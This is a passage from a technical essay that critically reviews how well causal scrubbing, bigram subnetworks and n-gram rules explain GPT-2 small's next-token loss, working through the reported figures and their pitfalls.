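These tokens are very easy to predict. Assuming the losses are in nats, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 85 percent, or 81 percent without working induction heads. GPT-2 small's loss on all of OpenWebText is about 3.1 nats. Redwood noted that the recovered share is lower when the loss is measured on all tokens instead of only the selected ones.

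The textbook account of induction specifies what each of an induction head's three inputs should depend on. In the "Nathan" example, the query at the second "N" should depend only on the embedding of "N", the key at "athan" only on what the previous-token head copied there from the first "N", and the value at "athan" only on the embedding of "athan". Redwood also tested whether the previous-token head attends only to the previous token. The researchers took its attention weights from the other text and kept only what it copied from the previous position in the real text.

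Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90 percent of the difference, the claim about keys 79 percent and the claim about queries 51 percent. Tested together, they recovered 35 percent, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194, much closer to the loss with no working induction heads than to the intact model's loss. Redwood had asked some of the researchers behind Anthropic's work on induction heads to guess the result from a description of the experiment, and their guesses were roughly right. So at least some experts already regarded the textbook account as a considerable simplification.

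Redwood then revised the account several times:

| Version | Values | Keys | Queries | All together | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 90% | 79% | 51% | 35% | 0.194 |
| Adds the typical effect of first-layer heads | 97% | 86% | 76% | 62% | 0.180 |
| Lets keys and queries use the last three tokens | 97% | 91% | 87% | 76% | 0.173 |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for keys and queries | 97% | 97% | 98% | 91% | 0.165 |
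| Simplifies three of those heads and scrubs the fourth | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 |

(The losses in the last column are conversions from the percentages: 0.213 minus the recovered share of 0.053.)

Heads in the first layer often attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way. The induction heads have presumably learned to account for this change, so Redwood's first revision included it in their input, while still taking the first layer's attention weights from the other text. The next revision allowed for matches longer than one token. If a passage contains "X A B" and later "X A", matching both "X" and "A" gives better evidence that "B" comes next than matching "A" alone.

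The jump to 91 percent came from three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token anywhere in the passage. Their attention weights vary a lot between texts, so using weights from a different text lowered the score considerably. Redwood stopped scrubbing these three heads and the previous-token head where they fed the keys and queries. This raised the score but made the explanation vaguer, because it no longer included a claim about what the four heads were doing.

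In the final revision in the table, Redwood tried to state it. In the first layer, every copy of a token has the same embedding, so attending to the copies should produce about the same output as attending to the current token alone. Redwood replaced the three heads' contribution to the queries with this simplified version and took the remainder, the difference between the real and simplified outputs, from the other text. It returned the keys to the earlier, more heavily scrubbed version. The score fell only from 91 to 86 percent, so the simplification seems to be mostly right.

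Redwood's introduction to the experiment gives 89 percent rather than 86. The higher figure comes from a version of the explanation that adds a rough rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as just after "a" or certain quotation marks.

In every version after the first, the damage from scrubbing all three inputs together was almost exactly the sum of the damage from scrubbing each one separately. In the last row of the table, scrubbing them separately does 3, 9 and 3 points of damage, and scrubbing them together does 14. For the first version, the textbook account, the separate figures add up to 80 points, but the combined damage is 65. A plausible reason is that when a head attends to the wrong place, it hardly matters whether it would have copied the right thing. The damage may add up more closely when the errors in an explanation are small.

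Even the 86 percent version mainly lists the paths that matter, and Redwood didn't consider it fully specific or understandable. Its score also can't be applied to GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers, each with an MLP. But if induction depends on this many extra paths in a two-layer model without MLPs, the two-head explanation probably isn't close to complete in GPT-2 small.

### The name circuit in GPT-2 small

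Alexandre Variengien, who had helped find the 26-head circuit for completing sentences with the right name, later used causal scrubbing to test it on GPT-2 small itself while at Redwood. The test measured the difference between the two names' logits, so its percentages are not shares of loss.

In the first version, Variengien scrubbed every attention head outside the circuit and accounted for the positions and inputs each circuit head was supposed to use. The MLPs could pass information freely along the circuit's paths because the original study had treated them as black boxes. The scrubbed model kept 50 percent of the original logit difference.

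The second version removed most of this freedom, which left only 22 percent. The early heads could still receive information through any path from the embeddings, and the first MLP could still process the names for the heads that copy them. But within the circuit, the heads had to pass information to each other directly.

A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between two answers. The intact model typically favoured the right name by about 40 to 1. The scrubbed model favoured it by about 6 to 1 when the MLPs were free and by a little over 2 to 1 when they were not.

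The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. Variengien used 100 samples, so the standard errors of the two averages are roughly 6 points if the samples were independent. The averages are precise enough to show that both scores are well below 100 percent and that the MLPs matter, but because the results varied so much, they describe few individual sentences well. Variengien didn't know why the results varied, but suspected that different names trigger different structures in the model.

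The original study reported a much better score of 87 percent for the same circuit, but its test differed in two ways. It used mean ablation, which was less destructive here than resampling. It also removed whole heads instead of connections, so a head in the circuit could still receive useful information from another even if the explanation included no connection between them. The 87 percent therefore partly reflects connections that the explanation left out.

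Variengien concluded that the circuit was a worse explanation than the original score had suggested, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's main claims. The circuit was probably still one of the best small sets of paths for understanding the task, but many other paths mattered too, and nobody had a succinct way to describe them. That seems fair to me. But for estimating how much of GPT-2 small is explained, the gap between 87 and 22 percent is a reason to check what a test left intact before accepting a circuit's score.

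### A high score with a loss worse than guessing

Redwood's other main experiment was on a three-layer transformer trained to judge whether a string of brackets is balanced, meaning that every opening bracket is properly closed. The model classified 99.99 percent of random strings correctly, with a loss of 0.0003.

The explanation was that two heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and contains equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. This explanation recovered 93 percent of the loss. Adding claims about how the model computes these things lowered the percentage, to 72 for the most detailed version.

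Redwood set the baseline by shuffling the right answers among the strings, which made them unrelated to the model's outputs. This gave a high loss of 4.30 because the model was almost always certain of its answer. Recovering 72 percent from that baseline still leaves a loss of 1.22.

A constant guess does better. About 26 percent of the strings were balanced, so a program that gives "balanced" a probability of 0.26 for every string has a loss of 0.57 and would score 87 percent on Redwood's scale.

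The researchers acknowledged this afterwards and apologised for leaving the comparison out of their results. They still thought the explanation was meaningful. A scrubbed model is as extremely confident as the original, so each wrong answer adds a lot to the loss even if most answers are right. They expected that rescaling its confidence to match its accuracy would be enough to make it much better than a constant guess. One commenter replied that nobody else should be expected to care about a score like this without very extensive justification.

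The arithmetic is right. Suppose a scrubbed model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 with half of the possible swaps and 0.01 with the other half. The average loss is 2.31 nats. If we averaged the two probabilities first, the right answer would get 0.5 and the loss would be 0.69 nats. Random swaps therefore add a penalty for inconsistency on top of the penalty for missing information. But we can't tell from the raw score how much of the loss is due to each. The rescaled model was a prediction rather than a result, so the commenter's objection stands until someone tests it.

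GPT-2 small is far less certain about its predictions than the bracket model, so the effect should usually be smaller. Anyone who scrubs it should still report the loss from predicting with token frequencies alone on the same text. If the scrubbed model's loss is higher than that, a high percentage mostly reflects a very bad baseline.

### Wrong explanations that pass

A false explanation can recover all of the loss if its errors cancel out in the average. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, posted in March 2023, tested the method on small artificial programs whose workings were known in advance. One program was supposed to say whether two binary digits differ, but it returned the first digit, which is right half the time. The false explanation was that only the second digit matters. Scrubbing under this explanation replaced the first digit at random, which changed the program's answers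 but left it right half the time, so the explanation recovered 100 percent of the loss.

The same thing can happen with next-token loss. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.4 at each of two positions, and scrubbing changes these to 0.2 and 0.8. The average loss is 0.92 nats before and after, because 0.4 × 0.4 equals 0.2 × 0.8. This couldn't happen with a perfect model, because scrubbing can't improve any of its predictions, but GPT-2 small's predictions are far from perfect.

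The method did well on a simpler problem in the same set of tests, a program that added four digits in a particular order. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders as explanations. Orders equivalent to the real one had a loss of about zero, and those that got more of the intermediate sums wrong had higher losses.

Cancellation can also happen inside the model. In the name task, some of GPT-2 small's heads make the right name less likely, perhaps as a check on other heads that are sometimes overconfident. If an explanation omits these heads, scrubbing removes their harmful effect. This improvement can make up for damage elsewhere, so Chan and colleagues warn that an incomplete explanation can look complete.

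Redwood found something similar in the bracket model. One claim concerned the information that reaches the head that checks bracket order. Drawing this information from a single text at each position gave a score of 77 percent. Drawing its components from several texts raised the score to 84 percent, although more swaps should have made the test harder. Some texts contained a signal that caused the head to misclassify the string as unbalanced, and mixing the components diluted this signal, so Redwood didn't accept the higher score as genuine.

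One proposed remedy is to let an adversary change the test in any way the explanation permits, looking for the worst result. Here the adversary would draw the components from the same text, which brings the score back to 77 percent. A worst-case test would also catch the error in the two-digit example. However, the worst result may be a poor measure of how wrong the explanation is overall.

Scrubbing also can't separate two properties that always occur together in the chosen texts. In the bracket model, an early version of the explanation left out the check for an opening bracket at the start and still recovered 88 percent, because most strings that pass one check also pass the other. Nobody could have told from that score that a check was missing. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the confusion of correlated features as a weakness of the method.

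### Loss or divergence

Many of these errors would be visible if researchers compared the scrubbed model's predictions with the original model's, instead of comparing their average losses. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

divergence = Σ p(w) ln [p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) is the original model's probability for token w, q(w) is the scrubbed model's, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the example with probabilities of 0.4, the average loss does not change, but the average divergence is at least 0.24 nats.

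Redwood's researchers considered measuring divergence but preferred the loss. They argued that a model's predictions contain a lot of noise, for instance from unrelated features that interfere with each other. To achieve a low divergence, researchers would have to explain all this noise, even though the noise does nothing for the model's performance. By that standard, they would also have to explain the outputs of a randomly initialised network, which has learned nothing.

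Matching a model's outputs doesn't guarantee a correct account of its internal mechanism. Suppose two components each produce the right answer and a third cancels one of them. An explanation that includes only one of the first two gives the right output but leaves out the other two components.

Loss has to be the main measure here, because the question is how much of GPT-2 small's next-token loss is explained. But there is little reason not to report the divergence too, or at least the average size of the change in surprisal on each token, since the same runs provide both loss and divergence. If an explanation recovers 95 percent of the loss but the divergence is large, either changes on different tokens probably happened to cancel out, or the explanation fails to capture a lot of noise. Looking at individual tokens might show which. *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* recommends this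 kind of check, and Redwood's researchers told its authors that they had started doing it too.

### An author's second thoughts

A few months after publication, Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret its scores. The experiments had produced scores like 20 and 50 percent, and it wasn't clear whether an explanation with such a score was basically wrong or mostly right but missing some minor factors. An explanation that scored 95 percent would have been easier to accept as basically correct.

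His proposed solution was to use the score while searching for an explanation, but to judge the finished explanation by whether it helps with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. Developers do roughly the same with language models, training them to reduce their loss but judging them largely by what they can do.

Shlegeris was more pessimistic about causal scrubbing in a later review. He still considered it the most reasonable available measure of how much of a behaviour researchers have explained, but he thought its main contribution was negative results, which had helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability. He doubted that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of non-toy models. He thought few people had adopted the method because it was annoying to implement and made their explanations look bad.

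A reply to the review listed some successes. For example, explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic held up quite well. These networks are much simpler than GPT-2 small, so the results support the method but do less to address Shlegeris's doubts about larger models.

### Later tests

More recent results suggest that the causal scrubbing standard is still very hard to meet, even for the sparsely connected models that Gao cites as progress. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the circuits they found in these models are not fully faithful by that standard.

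They split the test into two requirements. The first is that values with the same supposed meaning should be interchangeable. The second is that irrelevant values should be replaceable with any value the same node has on other text. Their circuits met the first requirement only for some tasks. In early experiments, the second requirement alone was much harder to meet than a mean-ablation test.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless defend mean ablation, arguing that although inserting an average may produce a state that never normally occurs in the model, this should usually make a circuit look worse, not better. They also checked that removing the circuit from the full model ruined the model's performance. Their defence is reasonable for deciding whether a circuit can do a task, but less convincing for measuring how much the circuit explains. The name circuit's score fell far under a stricter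 test, although that test changed more than the type of ablation.

The main alternative to causal scrubbing is the interchange intervention, and Barez and colleagues list the two as popular ways to validate an explanation. Interchange interventions belong to causal abstraction, a framework whose theory Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out in *Causal Abstraction*. While causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, an interchange intervention can also make a swap that should change the answer and check whether it changes as predicted. In the three-number example, if the input is (5, 0, 7) and we take A's value from (1, 0, 2), the network should switch from yes to no.

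This tests something that scrubbing can't, but one of Redwood's researchers objected that such swaps can push a model into states it never normally reaches, so a correct explanation might fail. *Position* (2026) warns that an incorrect explanation might pass, because some versions of the method use an optimiser to match parts of the network to parts of the explanation, and the optimiser can learn a spurious match that scores highly.

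Other recent work tests whether a score is better than chance. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) studies the effect of zeroing single heads in GPT-2 small and concludes that it supports a causal claim only if it exceeds the effect of removing comparable heads, on data not used to select the head. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) applies a similar idea to sets of heads. It repeats the selection process on data with swapped labels to measure how good a result selection can produce by chance.

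Causal scrubbing would benefit from the same kind of control. If an explanation of GPT-2 small keeps 5 percent of the model's connections and recovers 60 percent of the loss, it would be natural to compare that result with random sets of connections of the same size. Recovering 60 percent would be much less impressive if a random set recovered 50 percent.

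## What bigrams and longer n-grams account for

Bigrams are a natural place to start an inventory of GPT-2 small's mechanisms because they apply at every position in every text. Each position has a current token, so a table of bigram frequencies always gives some prediction, whereas a circuit that completes sentences with names is useless in most recipes. Chang and Bergen started with bigrams partly for this reason.

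### The direct path

Suppose we removed all twelve layers from GPT-2 small. The remaining model would look up the current token's embedding and immediately compare it with the output vector of every token in the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues write this as a product of two matrices:

logits = W_U W_E t

Here t identifies the current token, W_E contains the input embeddings and W_U contains the output vectors. The product W_U W_E is a table with one score for each pair of current and next tokens.

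This model gives the same probabilities after every "Barack", whatever came earlier. Suppose that in the training text "Obama" follows "Barack" 90 times out of 100, and treat everything else that follows as a single alternative. If the model gives "Obama" a probability of 0.90, its average loss after "Barack" is 0.33 nats. A more cautious 0.80 raises the loss to 0.36, and an overconfident 0.99 raises it to 0.47 because the ten misses become very expensive. For any current token a:

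average loss after a = −Σ p(b | a) ln q(b | a)

The sum runs over every possible next token b, p is how often b follows a in the text, and q is the model's probability. The loss is lowest when q equals p, so the best a model without layers can do is reproduce the bigram frequencies. Averaging over current tokens, each weighted by its own frequency f(a), gives the lowest loss that any bigram prediction can reach:

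H₂ = −Σ f(a) Σ p(b | a) ln p(b | a)

A real model without layers would do slightly worse than this, because it has to produce the bigram table's roughly 2.5 billion entries from 768 numbers per token.

In transformers with layers, the same product is the direct path, and it no longer needs to represent the whole bigram table. Elhage and colleagues suggest that it represents the bigrams that more general grammatical rules in the rest of the model don't predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

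### The symmetry problem and the first MLP

GPT-2 small is badly placed to use the direct path this way, because its shared matrix makes the path's scores symmetric. Writing e for a token's embedding and ignoring normalisation:

score of "Obama" after "Barack" = e(Obama) · e(Barack) = score of "Barack" after "Obama"

Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calls sharing the matrix unprincipled, though it doesn't affect performance much. GPT-3 has separate matrices.

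Equal scores don't have to produce equal probabilities, since softmax compares each score with those of the other candidates. "Obama" has many common continuations, and if they all had high scores, "Barack" could have a low probability after "Obama" despite its own high score. But this only helps up to a point. Let Z(a) be the sum of the exponentials of all the scores after token a, which is what softmax divides by. Because the scores are symmetric:

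Z(a) × q(b | a) = Z(b) × q(a | b)

Summing both sides over all a gives Z(b) = Σₐ Z(a) × q(b | a). Token frequencies satisfy the same equation when q matches the bigram frequencies, because every occurrence of b has some token before it. In ordinary text, where any token can eventually lead to any other, the equation has only one solution up to scale, so Z must be proportional to the token frequencies. The line above would then mean that "Barack Obama" is exactly as common as "Obama Barack". A symmetric table can therefore match the bigram frequencies perfectly only if every pair of tokens is equally common in both orders.

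The normalisation before the output loosens this constraint slightly, because it rescales the scores by an amount that depends on the current token. But it can't adjust the score for each ordered pair of tokens separately.

An MLP solves the problem easily because each of its neurons has separate input and output weights. A neuron whose input weights match "Barack" can have output weights that point towards "Obama":

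effect on the score of b = (neuron's activation on a) × (neuron's output weights · e(b))

Nothing makes this neuron respond to "Obama" or promote "Barack". The first MLP is the earliest place in the model where a neuron can do either without attention to other tokens.

An experiment in *Copy Suppression* (2023) suggests that GPT-2 small hardly needs the bare token embedding after the first MLP. The researchers subtracted each token's embedding from the residual stream just after that MLP, which removed the direct path and stopped later layers from reading the embedding. The average loss over the first 1,024 positions of 3,000 OpenWebText documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044 nats. Because of this effect, which Ryan Greenblatt originally found, the paper uses the first MLP's output, computed with attention switched off, as the model's "effective embedding" of a token.

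The direct path, in Elhage and colleagues' strict sense, seems to contribute nothing overall to GPT-2 small's performance. Bigram predictions can still contribute a lot, because the first MLP can produce them from the current token alone.

Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, suggest why the embedding might be such a poor starting point. They compared models that use one matrix for both input and output with similar models that use two, and found that the shared matrix ends up more like the separate output matrix than the separate input matrix. Training signals from the output dominate early in training and shape the matrix for scoring candidates, which makes the early layers' computations somewhat less effective. If GPT-2 small is similar, its first MLP has to turn a vector suited to the end of the model into one that the next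 eleven layers can use.

Chang and Bergen removed all the layers from a retrained replica of GPT-2 small, leaving only the embeddings and normalisation. The replica's surprisals then correlated with bigram surprisals at 0.680. Inserting a single fitted matrix between the input embedding and the output raised the correlation to 0.921. The matrix has about 590,000 entries and doesn't have to be symmetric. The embeddings therefore contain most of the information needed for bigram predictions, but the model has to transform them before comparing them with the output vectors.

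### Isolating a bigram subnetwork

To find where trained models make this transformation, Chang and Bergen looked for a small set of weights that would produce bigram predictions by itself. They froze all of the model's weights and trained a mask, which has one adjustable number m for each weight. A sigmoid function converts m into a value between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight:

mask value = 1 / (1 + exp(−m / T))

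Every m starts at 0, so every weight starts at half strength. The temperature T shrinks by a factor of 1.001 at each training step. If T starts at 1, an m of 0.05 gives a mask value of about 0.51 early in training. After 5,000 steps, T is 148 times smaller and the same m gives 0.999. By the end, almost every weight is either fully on or fully off, so rounding the mask to ones and zeros changes very little.

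Training adjusts the mask to reduce the sum of two terms:

cross-entropy between the bigram probabilities and the masked model's predictions + λ × average mask value

The first term rewards the masked model for matching bigrams. The second penalises it for keeping weights, and a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. Chang and Bergen trained masks with eight values of λ, from 0 to 1,000, on English web text from the OSCAR corpus. They did not mask the embeddings or normalisation parameters, so the mask for GPT-2 small covers 84.9 million weights.

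The match with bigrams stopped improving at about 10 million active weights in every model Chang and Bergen tested. That is around 12 percent of the weights covered by the mask in GPT-2 small, but only about 1 percent in the much larger Pythia 1B. The correlation of 0.979 for GPT-2 small is the highest among its subnetworks. For most of their other tests, they used a much sparser subnetwork with 904,866 active weights, or 1.07 percent of the total, which had a correlation of 0.952.

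Chang and Bergen found that these weights cluster in the first MLP, and also tested whether the first layer moves the model's internal vectors towards the next token. After each layer, they fitted one linear map from these vectors back to the current token's embedding and another forward to the model's final vector, then measured how much rotation each map required. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the median rotation back to the embedding from 0 to 56 degrees and reduced the rotation to the final vector from 71 to 46 degrees. The bigram subnetwork changed both rotations similarly, while a random subnetwork of the same size changed them much less. This is consistent with the first layer doing much of the conversion from current token to next token.

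The predictions are recognisably those of a bigram model. The subnetwork in GPT-2 large continued the prompt "This is a sentence that" with "the best way to be the best to the same time", in which most neighbouring words fit together but the whole does not make sense.

### The meaning of 0.624

The full GPT-2 small's correlation with bigram surprisals is 0.624. Squaring it gives 39 percent, which is a share of the variance in surprisal from token to token. This isn't a share of the loss either, because the loss is the average surprisal, and the average can be completely unrelated to the variance.

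Two simple predictors can recover the same share of a model's performance even when their surprisals correlate very differently with the model's. For example, if a model has surprisals of 1, 1, 5 and 5 nats on four tokens, its loss is 3 nats. A predictor with surprisals of 3, 3, 7 and 7 on those tokens and another with 7, 7, 3 and 3 both have a loss of 5 nats, so they recover the same share measured from any baseline. However, the first predictor's surprisals have a correlation of 1 with the model's, while the second's have a correlation of −1.

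The correlation also varies between models in ways that would be odd if it measured the share of loss explained. It is 0.680 for the replica of GPT-2 small, which has the same architecture, 0.582 for GPT-2 medium and 0.583 for GPT-2 large. In the Pythia family it falls steadily with size, from 0.737 in the 70-million-parameter model to 0.632 in Pythia 1B. Larger models rely more on earlier context, so the tokens they predict poorly are less often the ones that a bigram table predicts poorly.

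Chang and Bergen used correlations because they are easier to compare across models and take less computation, and reported that cross-entropy gave similar patterns. Correlation is a reasonable measure for deciding whether a subnetwork imitates bigrams.

### Ablating the subnetwork

Chang and Bergen measured loss on 1.2 million held-out tokens of OSCAR after removing the subnetwork. Removing random weights barely changed the loss, so the more useful comparison is with an "optimal" subnetwork, which they trained to imitate the full model's predictions with as few weights as possible.

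Removing the bigram subnetwork did about as much damage as removing the optimal one, and sometimes more, although the optimal subnetwork was always slightly larger. The paper shows these losses only in a bar chart, so it doesn't give a figure in nats for GPT-2 small.

When Chang and Bergen forced the optimal subnetworks to be very sparse, the subnetworks' predictions correlated more closely with bigram predictions than with those of the model they were supposed to imitate. Predicting bigrams is apparently the best use of a small number of weights, even when it isn't the training target.

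The bigram and optimal subnetworks also share more weights than chance would predict, but the overlap is weaker in GPT-2 small than the headline results suggest. In Pythia 1B, the optimal subnetwork contains 38 percent of the bigram subnetwork's weights, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. In GPT-2 small, it contains 14.3 percent, about 7 times the chance level and the lowest share of the five models tested.

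### Finding bigrams or building them

Training a mask might create a bigram predictor that the model didn't already have. Choosing which of 85 million frozen weights to keep is a powerful form of training, and even random weights offer a huge number of combinations.

Chang and Bergen tested this on the replica of GPT-2 small, with no penalty on the number of weights:

| What the replica contained | Correlation with bigrams |
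|---|---|
| Trained embeddings, no layers | 0.680 |
| Random weights throughout, with a trained mask | 0.759 |
| Trained embeddings, random layers, with a trained mask | 0.974 |
| Trained weights throughout, with a trained mask | 0.987 |

As long as the embeddings are trained, a mask over random layers does almost as well as a mask over trained ones, with a difference of only 0.013. A high correlation is therefore very weak evidence that the trained layers contained a bigram mechanism. It mostly confirms that the embeddings contain the right information and that a mask can extract it.

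Chang and Bergen acknowledge that their method could be too strong a probe. They reply that the weights it finds aren't arbitrary, because removing them ruins the model, and because they overlap with the optimal subnetwork and reproduce the first layer's shift towards the next token. Chang and Bergen don't claim that their bigram subnetwork is the only one that could make bigram predictions, or that the full model makes a hidden bigram prediction in its early layers and then refines it.

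The ablation result is the strongest part of this reply, because weights that imitated bigrams by chance should matter no more than a random set. It shows that the weights are important, but they may be important for reasons other than predicting bigrams, since later layers also use the first MLP's output for other things.

Changes during training provide some further support. Chang and Bergen estimated how well 500,000 weights could reproduce bigrams at different points in the training of Pythia 1B. The correlation with bigram predictions peaked at 0.949 after about 4,000 steps, then declined to 0.919 by the end of training. The peak came more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigrams. In the replica of GPT-2 small, the best subnetworks also appeared more than 1,000 steps after the full model had started to move away from bigrams. One explanation is that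 the model keeps learning bigrams for a while as it adds other skills, and later reuses some of those weights for more subtle predictions.

A more direct control for GPT-2 small would combine trained embeddings with random layers and limit the mask to about 900,000 weights, the size of the sparse subnetwork. The control in the table had no size limit, and masks without one typically keep about half of the weights. If a mask of the limited size over random layers did much worse than 0.952, that would be better evidence that training had put a compact bigram mechanism in the layers.

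### N-gram rules

Bigrams leave out everything before the current token. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how well longer n-grams describe a model's predictions, using a more flexible kind of rule than the usual table of counts. For each of the last few tokens, a rule does one of three things: it keeps the token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. The rule's prediction is then simply a ratio of counts in the training data:

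probability of b = (times the pattern occurs followed by b) / (times the pattern occurs)

Take the context "the tired dog". One rule keeps all three tokens and counts what follows "the tired dog". Another drops "tired" and counts what follows "the dog". A third uses a wildcard and counts what follows "the", any token and "dog", so it includes "the brown dog" and "the old dog". The wildcard is a crude way of recognising that the particular adjective may not matter. Suppose that only three words ever come next, with these invented probabilities:

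| Source of the prediction | slept | barked | ran | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| "the tired dog" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "the dog" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "the" + any token + "dog" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last column gives the largest difference on any one word, which is one of two distance measures Nguyen used. The other, half the sum of all the differences, gives the same values here. The first rule is closest to the model, so it is the "optimal rule" for this position. "Slept" is the most likely word under both the rule and the model, so the position counts as agreement.

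Nguyen applied 378 different rules to up to seven tokens of context and repeated this comparison at every position in some held-out text. Neither of the main models was GPT-2 small. One had 160 million parameters and 12 layers, and Nguyen trained it on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and learned from Wikipedia. The table shows how often each set of rules agreed with the model's top prediction:

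| Rules | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One token of context | 30.0% | 24.3% |
| Longest recent sequence found in the training data, up to seven tokens | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best of the recent sequences of one to seven tokens | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Best rule that keeps or drops tokens | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Best rule that keeps, drops or replaces tokens | 78.9% | 67.7% |

The last row gives the often-quoted figures of 79 and 68 percent. They are high enough to be interesting, especially since the TinyStories model's top prediction matched the actual next token only 69.6 percent of the time.

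### Why agreement isn't loss

Choosing which of the 378 rules to use at a given position requires already knowing the model's prediction. The second row of the table is the fairer test of a standalone n-gram model, because it always uses the longest sequence that occurs in the training data. Choosing among all the rules after the fact raises agreement by 22 points on TinyStories and 24 on Wikipedia.

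If there were one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each giving its token a probability of 1, some rule would always match any model's top prediction. Nguyen raises this problem and answers it by showing that the rules also get closer to the model's full set of probabilities. On TinyStories, half the sum of the absolute differences between the rule's probabilities and the model's averages 0.466 for the longest-sequence procedure and 0.274 for the best of all the rules. Even the best rule therefore puts, on average, more than a quarter of its probability on different tokens from the model.

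Agreement also doesn't measure whether a prediction is right. In one held-out story, Roxy loved to "climb", but the model and the best rule both predicted "play", so the position counted as agreement. The model and the rule can also agree on the top word but have different losses. In the example of the tired dog, if the next word is "barked", the model's loss is 1.61 nats and the rule's is 2.30, a difference of 0.69 nats.

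Nguyen's comparison of model sizes shows the same thing on a larger scale. Three models with 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters, each trained for one pass through TinyStories, had losses of 1.43, 1.28 and 1.22 nats. The best n-gram rules agreed with their top predictions 77.9, 77.9 and 78.2 percent of the time, when the rules were chosen to minimize half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities and the model's. The largest model's loss was 0.21 nats lower than the smallest's, but agreement was only 0.3 percentage points higher. If agreement measured the share of performance that n-grams explain, n-grams would have to describe the larger model's improvement as well as they describe what the smallest model could already do.

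Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations, and they don't identify any mechanism. They are also based only on sequence counts from the training data, so they miss patterns that a model picks up from its context, which is the function of induction heads.

Nguyen trained the same model five times on TinyStories, with the data in a different order each time. When the five models made similar predictions for a context, some n-gram rule usually gave predictions close to theirs, even if that exact context was rare in the training data. The rules tended to do badly when the models disagreed. A researcher trying to explain GPT-2 small with n-grams might start with the positions where several separately trained copies of the model agree.

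During training, the models' predictions first move towards rules with little context and later move away from them, while continuing to get closer to rules with six or seven tokens. Chang and Bergen found the same progression with bigrams.

### N-grams of any length

Seven tokens is a practical limit, since the number of distinct sequences grows quickly with their length and most of them occur only once. *Infini-gram* (Liu and Min, 2024) removes this limit by indexing a corpus of 5 trillion tokens with a suffix array instead of storing a table of counts. A suffix array is a list of all positions in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts at each one. Identical sequences are next to each other in the list, so a search can find every occurrence of a sequence of any length within milliseconds.

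One unbounded n-gram model predicts the next token by finding the longest ending of the current text that occurs anywhere in its corpus and counting what followed it. Its prediction is correct for 47 percent of tokens in human-written text. The longer match sometimes finds the right token when a model limited to five tokens misses it because the crucial word is further back.

The 47 percent measures how predictable text is to someone who can look up 5 trillion tokens, not how much of GPT-2 small n-grams explain. GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters can't store nearly that much. Liu and Min also found that adding their n-gram predictions to those of neural models greatly reduces the neural models' perplexity. The n-grams must therefore contain information that those models lack, and an explanation of a model shouldn't get credit for using information the model doesn't have.

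Accuracy is again a poor guide to loss. When the longest match occurs only once in the corpus, the raw counts give every token but one a probability of zero. If any other token comes next, the average loss is infinite, so the n-gram model needs smoothing, as a bigram table does.

For GPT-2 small, the n-gram counts would have to come from OpenWebText, because WebText was never released. Some rare sequences will have different counts in the two corpora, and this matters more for longer n-grams.

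### The parts that could implement n-grams

Using n-grams longer than bigrams requires attention, because only attention can bring in information from earlier tokens. Elhage and colleagues showed how this works in a transformer with one layer of attention heads and no MLP. Its logits are the sum of one term for the direct path and one for each head. A head can attend from the current token B to an earlier token A and raise the logit of a next token C. They call this pattern a skip-trigram, because any number of tokens can come between A and B.

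In "she sat at the piano and pressed the", an attention head at the second "the" could attend to "piano" and promote "keys", a pattern called a skip-trigram. One of Nguyen's rules would describe the same prediction by keeping "piano" and "the" and dropping the words between them. Elhage and colleagues could read skip-trigrams directly from the weights of their small model, but the heads' contributions are harder to separate in GPT-2 small, where the MLPs and later heads transform the outputs of earlier heads.

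MLP neurons can also detect n-grams. According to Chang and Bergen, a 2024 study by Elena Voita and colleagues found neurons that activate on specific tokens and promote the tokens that tend to follow. These neurons are essentially like the "Barack" neuron described earlier. To detect a longer sequence such as "the United", an attention head could first copy information about "the" to the position of "United", and a neuron could then respond to the combination and promote "States".

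Voita and colleagues found such neurons in every layer, whereas Chang and Bergen found that the shift towards the next token occurs mainly in the first layer. These results are compatible if the first layer makes the basic bigram prediction and later neurons adjust it for particular tokens. But a mask trained to use few weights would also tend to leave out later neurons that duplicate earlier ones, so the bigram subnetwork may understate how many layers contribute to bigram prediction in the full model.

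Finding a neuron that promotes "Obama" after "Barack" doesn't show how much that neuron reduces the loss. To measure the total effect of n-gram neurons on the loss, researchers would have to ablate or isolate all of them together on ordinary text.

### From n-grams to a share of the loss

Chang and Bergen report correlations, Nguyen reports agreement and distance, and Liu and Min report an accuracy of 47 percent. None of these can be used in the formula for loss recovered, which requires a loss in nats.

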